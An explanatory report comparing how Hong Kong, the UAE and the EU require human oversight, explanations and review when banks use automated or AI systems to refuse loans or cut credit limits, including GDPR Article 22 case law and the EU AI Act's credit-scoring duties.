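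The SFC may also add to its guidance. Its chief executive, Julia Leung, said in September that it was considering whether firms needed more help applying its existing principles to AI agents, according to the Hong Kong news agency report *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出* (香港中通社, 2026). This suggests the SFC intends to keep those principles. At the same event, the HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, described a toolkit for judging whether an individual AI use case is reliable. The HKMA is developing it with the Bank for International Settlements' innovation hub, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi central bank, and hopes to release it in early 2027.

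### High-impact decisions in the UAE

The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) published its Guidance Note on AI and machine learning on 11 February 2026. The Note applies to all institutions the central bank licenses (CBUAE, 2026). According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector*, the principles are not binding but make clear what the central bank expects. The Dubai International Financial Centre is a separate legal jurisdiction with its own regulator.

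The Note defines a high-impact decision as one that a firm makes using AI and that materially affects a customer's access to financial products or services. It gives loan applications and insurance claims as examples. The definition isn't limited to generative AI, so it could include a decision made using a machine learning model that only produces a credit score.

The Note recognises three levels of oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and no direct human involvement. Firms should match the level to the risk for consumers. They may use the third level only for "low-risk, non-material processes with appropriate controls in place", which would hardly include refusing a loan.

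It is less certain whether a person must make the final decision on a loan. The Note emphasises human oversight of decisions with "significant implications" for consumers but does not state outright that a person must make each one. FinBox's *What the CBUAE's AI guidance means for credit decisioning in the UAE* treats this as a requirement for high-impact decisions, but FinBox sells credit software designed around its reading of the Note. The UAE law firm Hadef & Partners reads the Note more carefully in *AI in Banking & Finance in the UAE* (2026). It counts credit approvals as high-impact and thinks a fully automated credit decision is unlikely to meet expectations if no human can intervene. On this reading, a bank could let its model refuse applicants as long as staff monitored the refusals and could reverse them.

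The UAE's guidance gives customers more options than Hong Kong's 2024 circular does. Customers can request human review, challenge an AI-driven decision, correct inaccurate data and use a complaints process. Banks should explain the logic behind AI-assisted decisions and provide disclosures in Arabic and English. They need only consider offering an opt-out where the potential effect on the customer makes it appropriate.

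The Note is backed by a binding law, CBUAE's *Consumer Protection Regulation* (2020), which requires firms to have clear and reasonable ways to resolve complaints. It defines a consumer as anyone who obtains a financial product or "may prospectively obtain" one, which should include a refused applicant. It defines a complaint as any written or spoken expression of dissatisfaction to an employee. An "error", by contrast, is an outcome contrary to an agreement, an understanding, or the firm's own policy or procedures. If the bank's policy was to count only current income, the couple's refusal would probably not be an error, but they could still complain. The Regulation would entitle them to a complaints process, but the expectation that a person will reconsider the AI's decision comes from the Note, which is not binding.

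### An automatic cut to a credit limit

A cut to existing credit is harder to classify than a refused loan. Suppose a cardholder who has never missed a payment starts having her salary paid into an account at another bank. The card issuer's model treats this as a loss of income and cuts her limit by three quarters. She learns of the cut when a shop declines her card.

In Hong Kong, her protection would depend on the type of model the bank used. If a conventional model cut her limit, the 2024 circular would not apply, and any review would have to come from the HKMA's other principles or the bank's own procedures. The circular might apply if the bank used a large language model to read account histories and set limits, but the bank could argue that this is back-office work and not a customer-facing application, even though it affects the customer. If a conventional model cut the limit and a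 chatbot explained the cut to her, the circular would clearly cover the chatbot, and a person might have to check that the explanation was accurate. That person could correctly confirm that the bank cut her limit because her salary payments had stopped, and still leave the cut in place.

In the UAE, the type of software would matter much less than the effect on her. Losing three quarters of her limit seems to be a material loss of access to credit, although the Note's examples concern applications and claims, not cuts to existing credit. If the bank agreed that the loss was material, it would have to involve people in the process, and she could ask for a review and correct its record of her income. If it had lowered her limit by only 3%, it could reasonably call the effect immaterial. The bank has to decide where between those figures an effect becomes material, so the word "materially" gives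 it back some of the discretion that a named category was supposed to remove.

The form of oversight would greatly affect the staff time required. If the bank made 20,000 such cuts in a quarter, reviewing each one in advance for ten minutes would take about 3,300 hours, roughly a quarter's work for eight full-time employees. If the bank instead reviewed cuts only on request, and 3% of the affected cardholders asked, reviews of half an hour each would take 300 hours. As with the retiring couple, only the customer can supply the missing fact, but by the time this cardholder appeals, the shop has declined her card. The bank could avoid this by giving her a week's notice of the cut and a number to call.

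### What a named list changes

A broker in Hong Kong knows before it buys a language model that a person must check any investment advice the model writes. The SFC's staff can ask who checked a given piece of advice, which is simpler than judging whether the firm chose a sensible formula for its risk ratings. A low internal rating would not excuse the broker from the review. The broker also could not argue, as a bank might under Singapore's method, that having a reviewer made the use less risky and the reviewer therefore unnecessary.

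A firm can still gain from describing a use as one that isn't on the list. DigiconAsia points out that the line between client-facing and internal uses may be unclear in practice. Suppose an analyst has a model summarise a 300-page prospectus, then uses the summary to write a research note for clients. The firm might call the summary internal, but a mistake in it could end up in the note. In a dispute like this, a supervisor could at least check the facts, such as where the summary went.

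A list of named uses can also include cases where human review is not worth the effort. If a model corrects the spelling in a published research report, the new text is still research for clients, so a strict reading would require someone to check it for factual accuracy. Singapore's method would let the firm give that task a low risk rating and use the reviewer's time elsewhere.

A list can also leave out uses that matter. Regulators list the uses that worry them at the time, and in 2024 Hong Kong's regulators were worried about language models that invent facts. As a result, the HKMA's circular gives more protection to a customer who talks to a new chatbot than to one who is refused a loan by an old scorecard. The SFC made its list non-exhaustive to guard against omissions, but a firm must then decide for itself whether an unlisted use is just as risky, and it has the same incentive to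 underrate the risk as it would without a list.

The UAE's definition should stay useful for longer, because it would cover a new kind of AI as soon as a firm used it to decide who gets credit. However, it is less clear about cases such as the reduced credit limit. The central bank could reduce this uncertainty by adding a threshold, for example by treating any cut of more than a quarter as high-impact. A bank could stay below that threshold by making two cuts of 20% a month apart, so the threshold would have to apply to the total cut over a longer period.

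## The European Union's right to human intervention in automated loan refusals

When software refuses someone a loan in the European Union (EU), the applicant can usually ask for a person to review the case, regardless of how the bank rates its model's risk. This right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and a newer directive on consumer credit extends it. Article 22 applies to simple scorecards as well as neural networks. The GDPR is binding, unlike the guidance in Singapore, Hong Kong and the UAE. Applicants can go to court or complain to a data protection authority, which can fine the bank. Of the main regimes, the EU's is the closest to a uniform requirement, although it does not require a person to approve every loan.

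### What Article 22 forbids and allows

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so a bank that runs a forbidden system breaks the law even if no applicant objects. The CJEU's interpretations of EU law bind national courts.

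A decision is solely automated if no person plays a meaningful part in it. It is still solely automated if an employee types in the applicant's details or posts the refusal letter, because neither task affects the outcome.

Refusing a loan does not usually change anyone's legal rights, so credit cases tend to depend on whether the effect is "similarly" significant. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's data protection authorities also mention credit eligibility decisions in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018. Smaller changes, such as a slight cut to a card limit, are less certain to qualify. An authority or court would judge them by the cardholder's situation, not by the bank's internal risk rating.

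The prohibition has three exceptions. A bank may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, so a bank that offered no other way to get a loan would struggle to rely on it.

The contract exception suits lenders better, but lenders and their critics disagree about what "necessary" means. A bank that receives 50,000 online applications a month and promises an answer within minutes can argue that it could not offer such loans if employees made the decisions. A critic could reply that the bank could approve loans automatically and have a person check only the refusals. In their guidelines, the authorities lean towards the critic, since they treat automation as unnecessary where a less intrusive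 method would work. But they also accept that the volume of applications alone can make routine human involvement impractical.

A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects the same rights in national laws that authorise automated decisions. The retiring couple could therefore explain their severance payment to a person and ask for a new decision.

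Article 22 requires a person to take part in every significant decision unless an exception applies. Under an exception, software may refuse everybody below the cutoff, and a person becomes involved only when an applicant asks. Lenders that automate refusals need an exception, so in practice the article mostly guarantees that applicants can contest a refusal.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

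Lenders often buy scores from a credit bureau, which raises the question of who has made the decision. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German bureau Schufa supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa what data it held and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. Schufa gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against Schufa. OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

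The CJEU considered each condition of Article 22. The GDPR does not define "decision", but under its preamble the term includes any "measure" that significantly affects a person, and the judges considered this broad enough to cover a calculated probability of repayment. Nobody disputed that Schufa produced its scores automatically. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score was low. The score therefore affected OQ significantly, even though Schufa does not refuse loans itself.

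The Court concluded that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The bureau may do this only under one of the three exceptions.

The judges were worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. OQ would have had a right to an explanation only from the bank, which could not have explained the score because banks generally do not know how a bureau calculates its scores. The bureau could have declined to explain it because it had made no decision.

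Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the ruling's reach depends on the facts, which the Court took from the Wiesbaden judges. The Court did not say how heavily a bank must rely on a score for that to count as strong reliance. Suppose that 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. One bank refuses 980, which resembles the Wiesbaden finding. The other refuses 600, so it must be giving considerable weight to something else. The same score could then count as a decision at the first bank but only as information at the second, and the bureau would need to know how its customers use its scores to tell whether it was complying with the law.

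The Court also left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised Schufa's scoring. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated how firms use scores but not how bureaus produce them.

It is less clear whether the judgment covers a bank's own rating system, such as the one that failed the retiring couple. The Court's definition of a decision seems wide enough, but its concern about a gap would not apply, because the bank that refused the couple would also hold the explanation. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority said the ruling had wider implications because AI systems, like credit bureaus, often do preparatory work for decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. This opinion is not a ruling, but it suggests how at least one regulator might treat a bank that relies almost entirely on its own model.

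Authorities have since applied Article 22 to scoring outside lending. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 had acted unlawfully by producing automated scores that led an energy supplier to reject a customer, PPC Land reports. The authority restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more information.

### The explanation a bank owes

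Applicants can hardly contest a bank's refusal if they do not know the reason for it. The GDPR therefore entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract.

The phone company refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. When CK challenged that refusal, a second court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive the mathematical formula,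 her value for each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule.

The CJEU held that a person is entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

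For the retiring couple, such an explanation might be that the bank would have approved the loan if they had had a monthly income of €1,800. They would realise that the bank had counted their income as zero, and would know to send the pension letter. But most refusals have more than one such explanation. The bank could tell them just as truthfully that it would have approved the loan if they had had a larger deposit in their account, and they might never learn that it had overlooked the pension. An explanation helps most if it identifies the factors that mattered most to the refusal and the values the bank used for them.

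Companies often object that such details are trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that wants to withhold information for this reason must give it to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule that trade secrets normally prevail.

### A fine over credit card refusals

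Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, announced on 30 September 2025 that it had fined a financial company €492,000. According to the HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company's software had rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them the information the law requires.

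The authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, says the answers were so general that the customers could not understand the refusals. It sets out what the company should have done. When a firm collects an applicant's data, it must explain in plain terms the criteria its system uses. It must also tell refused applicants who ask which factors were decisive in their case. The authority reasoned that only then can applicants use their rights to a human review, to state their view and to contest the decision.

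A vague answer is especially unhelpful to a customer with good credit standing. Suppose the card issuer automatically rejects anyone who has moved house three times in a year, and its records wrongly show three moves for a customer who has moved once. If the issuer told her only that her "overall profile" did not meet the criteria, she would have nothing to correct. If it mentioned the moves, she could quickly prove the mistake, and the person reviewing her case would know what to check.

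Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained automated credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*. The bank accepted the fine, which the authority had reduced considerably because the bank cooperated and improved its procedures. Together they worked out wording that explained refusals to applicants while protecting the bank's legitimate secrets. This undercuts the argument that lenders must choose between explaining refusals and protecting their secrets, at least for card applications.

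The two cases are good evidence that regulators enforce the duty to explain, but neither fine was for the lack of a human reviewer. The cases also do not establish how thorough a review has to be once an applicant gets one.

### Reviewers in name only

The word "solely" gives banks an obvious way to try to avoid Article 22. A bank could pay an employee to confirm every refusal the software recommends, then claim that a person made the decision. If the claim succeeded, applicants would lose the rights that come with an automated decision, including the right to have a person reconsider it, and would be worse off than if the bank had employed no reviewer. Züger and colleagues write that the article has led firms to add people to automated processes as a formality.

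Under the data protection authorities' guidelines, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A decision remains solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's result without any real influence on it. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect firms to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The guidelines are not law, but the authorities also enforce the GDPR, and the CJEU relied on the guidelines when it explained the duty to give reasons.

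An underwriter who confirms 400 refusals in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, which may be enough to spot a typing error but not to read a year of account history. If she sees only a red light and a score, she cannot consider all the relevant data however long she has. An authority would have good grounds to treat those refusals as solely automated. A colleague who handles 20 files a day, can telephone applicants and can approve a loan herself would probably provide enough human involvement, even if she upheld most refusals.

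The test resembles the Financial Stability Board's, but failing it has more serious consequences. A bank that fails may have been making unlawful decisions if it assumed that Article 22 didn't apply because it had human reviewers, and so never arranged for an exception or offered the safeguards.

In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court ruled that the credit bureau's score was itself a decision, so Article 22 applied to the bureau whatever happened at the bank. Züger and colleagues interpret the judgment to mean that a decision is still automated if a person merely accepts the machine's recommendation. The Court did not quite say this, but its ruling gives much the same protection, because a token reviewer at the bank would not exempt the score from Article 22.

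The two answers can conflict. If the careful underwriter studies 1,000 applications with low bureau scores and refuses 980 because she finds that the scores were right, then under the guidelines she made those decisions. Yet the bank refuses almost everyone with a low score, which was the Wiesbaden court's evidence that lenders draw strongly on scores. Her independent judgment should matter if "draws strongly" means that the score causes the refusal. If a close match between scores and refusals is enough, her judgment would not matter, and the bureau would still owe the applicants an explanation.

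Applicants cannot see what a reviewer did with their file, but the GDPR requires the firm to demonstrate that it complies. A bank that claims its review is meaningful should therefore have records to prove it.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in October 2023, avoids most of this argument. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, gives consumers the right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. A lender cannot avoid this right by adding a human reviewer, even a genuine one, because the assessment would still involve automated processing. The preamble justifies the right by the high stakes and cites the EU's AI Act, which classes credit scoring as high-risk.

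The directive describes human intervention as a right to three things:

- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision
- the chance to express a point of view to the lender
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment used automated processing, the lender must also tell the consumer about the right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. This fills a gap in the Financial Stability Board's advice on appeals.

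The rest of the directive gives a reviewer some standards. If two people apply together, the lender must assess their joint ability to repay. It must use relevant and accurate information about their finances, which may include assets and sources of repayment other than income. It may not rely only on their credit history. The retiring couple could therefore argue that the system assessed them incorrectly if it ignored their severance payment, which is a stronger position than asking the bank to make an exception.

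According to the preamble, a human review need not lead to credit, and the lender may refuse even after a positive assessment. The lender must refuse if the assessment suggests that the borrower is unlikely to repay, so a reviewer could not lawfully approve a couple with no savings and no pension out of sympathy.

The provision on review sets no deadline and does not say what authority or training the reviewer needs, so the quality of reviews could vary as much as it does under the GDPR. In *Consumer rights in the creditworthiness assessment by automated data processing*, Guillem Izquierdo thinks the safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers.

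The ban on using health data to assess creditworthiness prevents lenders from penalising the sick, but it could also work against an applicant. Suppose a woman missed three payments while in hospital and has since returned to work. On a literal reading of the rule, a reviewer could consider her recovered income but not her illness, even though it is the best reason to disregard the missed payments.

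The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers loans below €200 and many "buy now, pay later" agreements, which the previous law left out. It excludes loans secured by a mortgage and most loans above €100,000. The table compares the directive's scope with that of Article 22 in five invented cases.

| Case | Article 22 | Consumer Credit Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a €5,000 personal loan | Applies | Applies |
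| An underwriter studies the file and a computer-generated score, then refuses the same loan | Probably does not apply to the bank's decision | Applies |
| Software refuses a mortgage | Applies | Does not apply |
| Software cuts a cardholder's existing limit by three quarters | Probably applies | Probably does not apply |
| Software refuses a loan to a limited company | Does not apply | Does not apply |

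Neither law clearly covers the reduced card limit. The directive's right concerns the assessment before a lender grants credit, so the cardholder whose salary had moved to another bank would probably have to rely on Article 22. She would need to show that the cut affected her significantly and that no person had really considered it.

Unlike a regulation such as the GDPR, a directive also has to be written into national law. Member states had to pass these laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). In a country that met both dates, the right had applied for about two weeks by early December 2026. Elsewhere, a consumer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private bank, and would have to use Article 22 of the GDPR or existing national law until the country complied.

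Germany had only a draft bill shortly before the first deadline. In a presentation on the directive, Muller found that the bill included all the obligations on creditworthiness assessment but did not specify the duty to explain credit decisions. If the enacted law is equally vague, German courts may well use the Dun & Bradstreet judgment to decide what an explanation must contain.

### Proposals to change Article 22

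In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would list the cases in which firms may make automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. An automated decision could also count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would settle the argument over the contract exception in the lenders' favour. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human intervention afterwards.

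Supporters regard the Commission's wording as a clarification. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also opposed the departure from a general ban. The critics are right that starting from a prohibition matters, because a lender then has to justify leaving people out of the decision. Under the Commission's wording, it would have little reason to consider whether employees could handle its refusals.

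Member states seem to have been unconvinced as well. In February 2026, a compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, apparently dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that Cyprus, which then chaired the Council, presented a revised compromise on 27 May. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) records that fourteen member states were still commenting on the package in June. Article 22 cannot change until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a text, so the existing wording still binds lenders. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has already changed its own version of these rights.

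If the Commission's wording became law, it would matter most for mortgages and other credit outside the Consumer Credit Directive. A consumer who was refused a loan covered by the directive could still ask for a review under the national law implementing it, even if the bank no longer had to show that it needed to automate the refusal.

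## The EU AI Act's oversight duty for credit scoring

The EU regulates credit scoring systems as well as the decisions that lenders base on them. The AI Act, a binding regulation from 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires some others to be transparent, and leaves most alone. It classes software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and every high-risk system must allow for human oversight. The Act is therefore risk-based between categories and uniform within each one. A bank cannot rate its own credit scoring model as medium risk, as it might in Singapore, because legislators have decided that credit scoring is risky.

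Lenders do not have to comply until 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed these duties. The applicant's separate right to human intervention under the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive does not depend on that date.

### Which systems are high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas from biometrics to the courts. The entry on credit covers AI systems meant "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud (SpringLex, 2024). Natural persons are people, as opposed to companies.

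The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define creditworthiness in this entry as a person's ability and willingness to pay. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a traffic light like the one in the German banks would count if the system behind it is AI. A score counts even if it only supports an underwriter's decision, and so does one that a credit bureau sells to lenders.

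A credit model remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output, because the classification depends on what the model is for. This rule avoids the circular reasoning possible under Singapore's method.

The guidelines are less strict about the edges of the category, as these examples show.

| AI system | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants for personal loans or mortgages | Yes |
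| Scores applicants only for travel loans or premium credit cards | No |
| Sets interest rates, separately from the credit assessment | No |
| Assesses applicants and sets their rates in one process | Yes |
| Assesses only companies, from their accounts | No |
| Looks for early signs of default among existing borrowers, solely for the bank's internal risk management | No |
| Handles complaints about refusals without reassessing the applicant | No |

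The exclusion of travel loans is open to challenge. The Annex III entry does not distinguish between types of loan. The Commission bases the exclusion on the heading above the entry, which refers to "essential private services", and on the Act's preamble. Someone borrowing to reach a dying parent might reasonably consider the loan essential. But few lenders are likely to benefit from the exclusion, because a system that also scores ordinary personal loans is high-risk, and the provider must prove that its system serves only non-essential purposes.

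The Act's treatment of pricing matters more, because a high interest rate can put a loan out of a borrower's reach just as a refusal would. A borrower offered 19% instead of the 8% she expected would pay about €3,400 more on a €10,000 loan over five years. If a separate system set her rate, that system would not be high-risk under the Act, even if it used her credit score.

The cardholder whose limit the bank cut by three quarters is in a less certain position, because the Commission counts offering a higher card limit as an essential service but does not mention lowering one. The bank might describe the model that detected her missing salary as internal risk monitoring, but that would be hard to defend once the bank used the model to decide how much she could borrow.

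The fraud exception applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose. The Commission's examples include tools that spot forged identity documents and income statements. Such a tool is exempt even if the bank uses its output when assessing creditworthiness. Suppose it mistook the retiring couple's severance letter for a forgery because of an unusual layout, and the bank refused the loan. The couple would face the same consequences as from a low score, but the Act's oversight duty would not cover the tool. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* notes that the Act has no equivalent exception for AI that assesses risk or sets prices in life and health insurance.

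### Systems that only prepare a decision

Article 6(3) works as a filter. It removes a system from the high-risk category if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* lists four ways to qualify:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
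- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their economic situation. Credit scoring does this, so the filter can exempt only tools used alongside a scoring model.

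For example, software that sorts an applicant's uploaded documents into folders would probably qualify. If it also labelled some documents as more useful than others, the Commission would no longer consider the task narrow, because it would involve a judgment that might steer the underwriter. If the software recommended a refusal, its task could not count as preparatory, even if an underwriter made the final decision.

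Software that reads payslips is harder to classify. The Act's preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But the Commission treats several components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision. If the software read a monthly pension of €1,800 as €180 and passed that figure to the scoring model, the error could decide the application. A bank would therefore be wise to treat the software as part of the scoring system.

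Human review can matter here, but only as evidence that the tool's task is limited. In an example about healthcare benefits, the Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports because the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding. A lender could make a similar argument for a tool that summarises bank statements if underwriters also had to check the statements. If underwriters stopped reading the statements, they would in effect be using the summary as the assessment.

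The provider decides whether its system qualifies, which raises the same concern about self-assessment as in Singapore. But the Act gives the provider less discretion, because the provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities on request. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, notes that the provider must also register the system in a public database.

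### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 mainly requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A bank that develops and uses its own model is both the provider and the "deployer", the Act's term for a firm that uses a system.

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out five things that the system must enable overseers to do. In a lending system, they might work as follows:

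- **Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions.** The documentation could state that the model counts only regular income, which would alert an underwriter to cases like the retiring couple's.
- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The screen could ask underwriters to record their own view before it shows them the score.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** An underwriter should know that most applicants with a 12% probability of default would repay.
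- **Disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.** If the software sends refusal letters within seconds, staff must at least be able to reopen an application and approve it.
- **Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** Pending applications could go to underwriters. If the software instead refused every application it had not finished processing, stopping it would protect the bank but not the applicants.

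Neither Article 14 nor Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, requires a person to approve each credit decision. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding someone in a crowd by their face. In most settings, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The AI Act itself therefore allows a lender to refuse applicants automatically if competent people monitor the system and can intervene, which is known as human-on-the-loop oversight.

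Article 14 is also risk-based. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the system must give overseers the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". A shop that offers €300 of credit, with staff on hand to reconsider refusals, might only need to check a sample of decisions each month. A bank that refuses mortgages automatically would need closer monitoring and more underwriters. Proportionality affects the amount and form of oversight, but it should not allow a lender to conclude that nobody needs the power to override the model.

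The provider must identify the oversight measures before it sells the system or puts it into service. A company that sells one model to fifty banks may not know whether each bank will use it to advise underwriters or to reject applicants automatically. Its instructions must therefore cover both uses or limit how banks may use the model.

### The people a lender must assign

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a lender to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this wording from the version of the Act in force since July 2026. Unlike the Financial Stability Board's draft, the Act does not mention incentives, so paying underwriters a bonus for speed would not clearly breach it. A regulator could still argue that an underwriter given one minute per file lacks the necessary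 support.

The lender may organise its staff as it likes, as long as it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Suppose a lender that refuses 10,000 applications a month assigns two full-time employees to oversee its model. If each spends 140 hours a month reading files, at 20 minutes a file, they can study 840 refusals. If they picked files at random, they would have about an 8% chance of reading the retiring couple's file. They could improve those odds by concentrating on applicants with large savings and no recorded income.

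Lenders must also make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Each lender must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, even if the system only assists the person who decides. This notice could prompt a refused applicant to ask for a human review under other EU laws.

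### The overlap with banking law

Financial regulation already requires banks to control their credit models. In 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for the EU's banks, compared those obligations with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that the EBA sent the results to the Commission in a letter dated 21 November and published the letter on 17 December.

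According to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*, the EBA found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules and called the existing capital and governance rules technology-neutral. The two sets can still duplicate each other, however. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Act gives banks targeted exemptions or other relief from some requirements, but not from those on human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity, even though financial law already covers these subjects extensively.

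Under Article 26 of the Act, a bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance automatically meets its duty to monitor a high-risk system, but not its duty to assign competent overseers. The bank could use the same employees and records to comply with both the financial rules and the Act, but it would have to show that they met the Act's standard too.

The overlap is greatest where a bank uses one model both to decide on loans and to calculate how much capital it must hold against losses. Capital rules encourage this, because a bank that wants to use its own ratings for the capital calculation must also use them in its lending (the "use test"). Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a model that serves both purposes is high-risk. If the bank has two separate systems, only the one that assesses applicants is high-risk, even if each uses the other's output. The authorities would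 decide case by case whether the systems were really separate.

Some duplication is justified because the two sets of rules protect different people. Capital rules are meant to keep the bank solvent, so they focus mainly on loans that might go bad. A model could therefore pass every capital test while regularly rejecting people who would have repaid. The AI Act is meant to protect applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, so an overseer who took that aim seriously would look for mistaken refusals as well as bad loans.

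EBA officials seem to want more human involvement than the Act requires. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*, Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said that people should check the results when banks use AI for credit assessments. She wanted checks at numerous points in a chain of AI processes, not only at the end. She did not say that a person must check every result, and her interview remarks do not create a legal duty, but they suggest what a bank's supervisor might ask about.

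### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date for credit scoring and other uses in Annex III is 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The regulation is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, which is still under negotiation.

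The legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and procedures, and the technical standards were late. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A bank designing a credit model still has no official standard for effective human oversight.

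The classification guidelines are late too. The Act required the European Commission to issue them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. Secure Privacy reported in July that the consultation would end on 23 July and that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of the year.

A credit scoring system already in use before 2 December 2027 does not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 unless its design changes significantly after that date. A bank could therefore introduce a model in November 2027 and run it for years without complying. The Commission says banking law's definition of a material model change will be relevant to deciding which changes are significant.

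This could discourage improvements. Suppose a bank discovered in 2028 that its old model ignored severance payments. Redesigning the model might bring it under the Act, whereas leaving it alone would not. Staff could instead correct the affected cases by hand, but only if they could find them.

### Whether old scorecards should count

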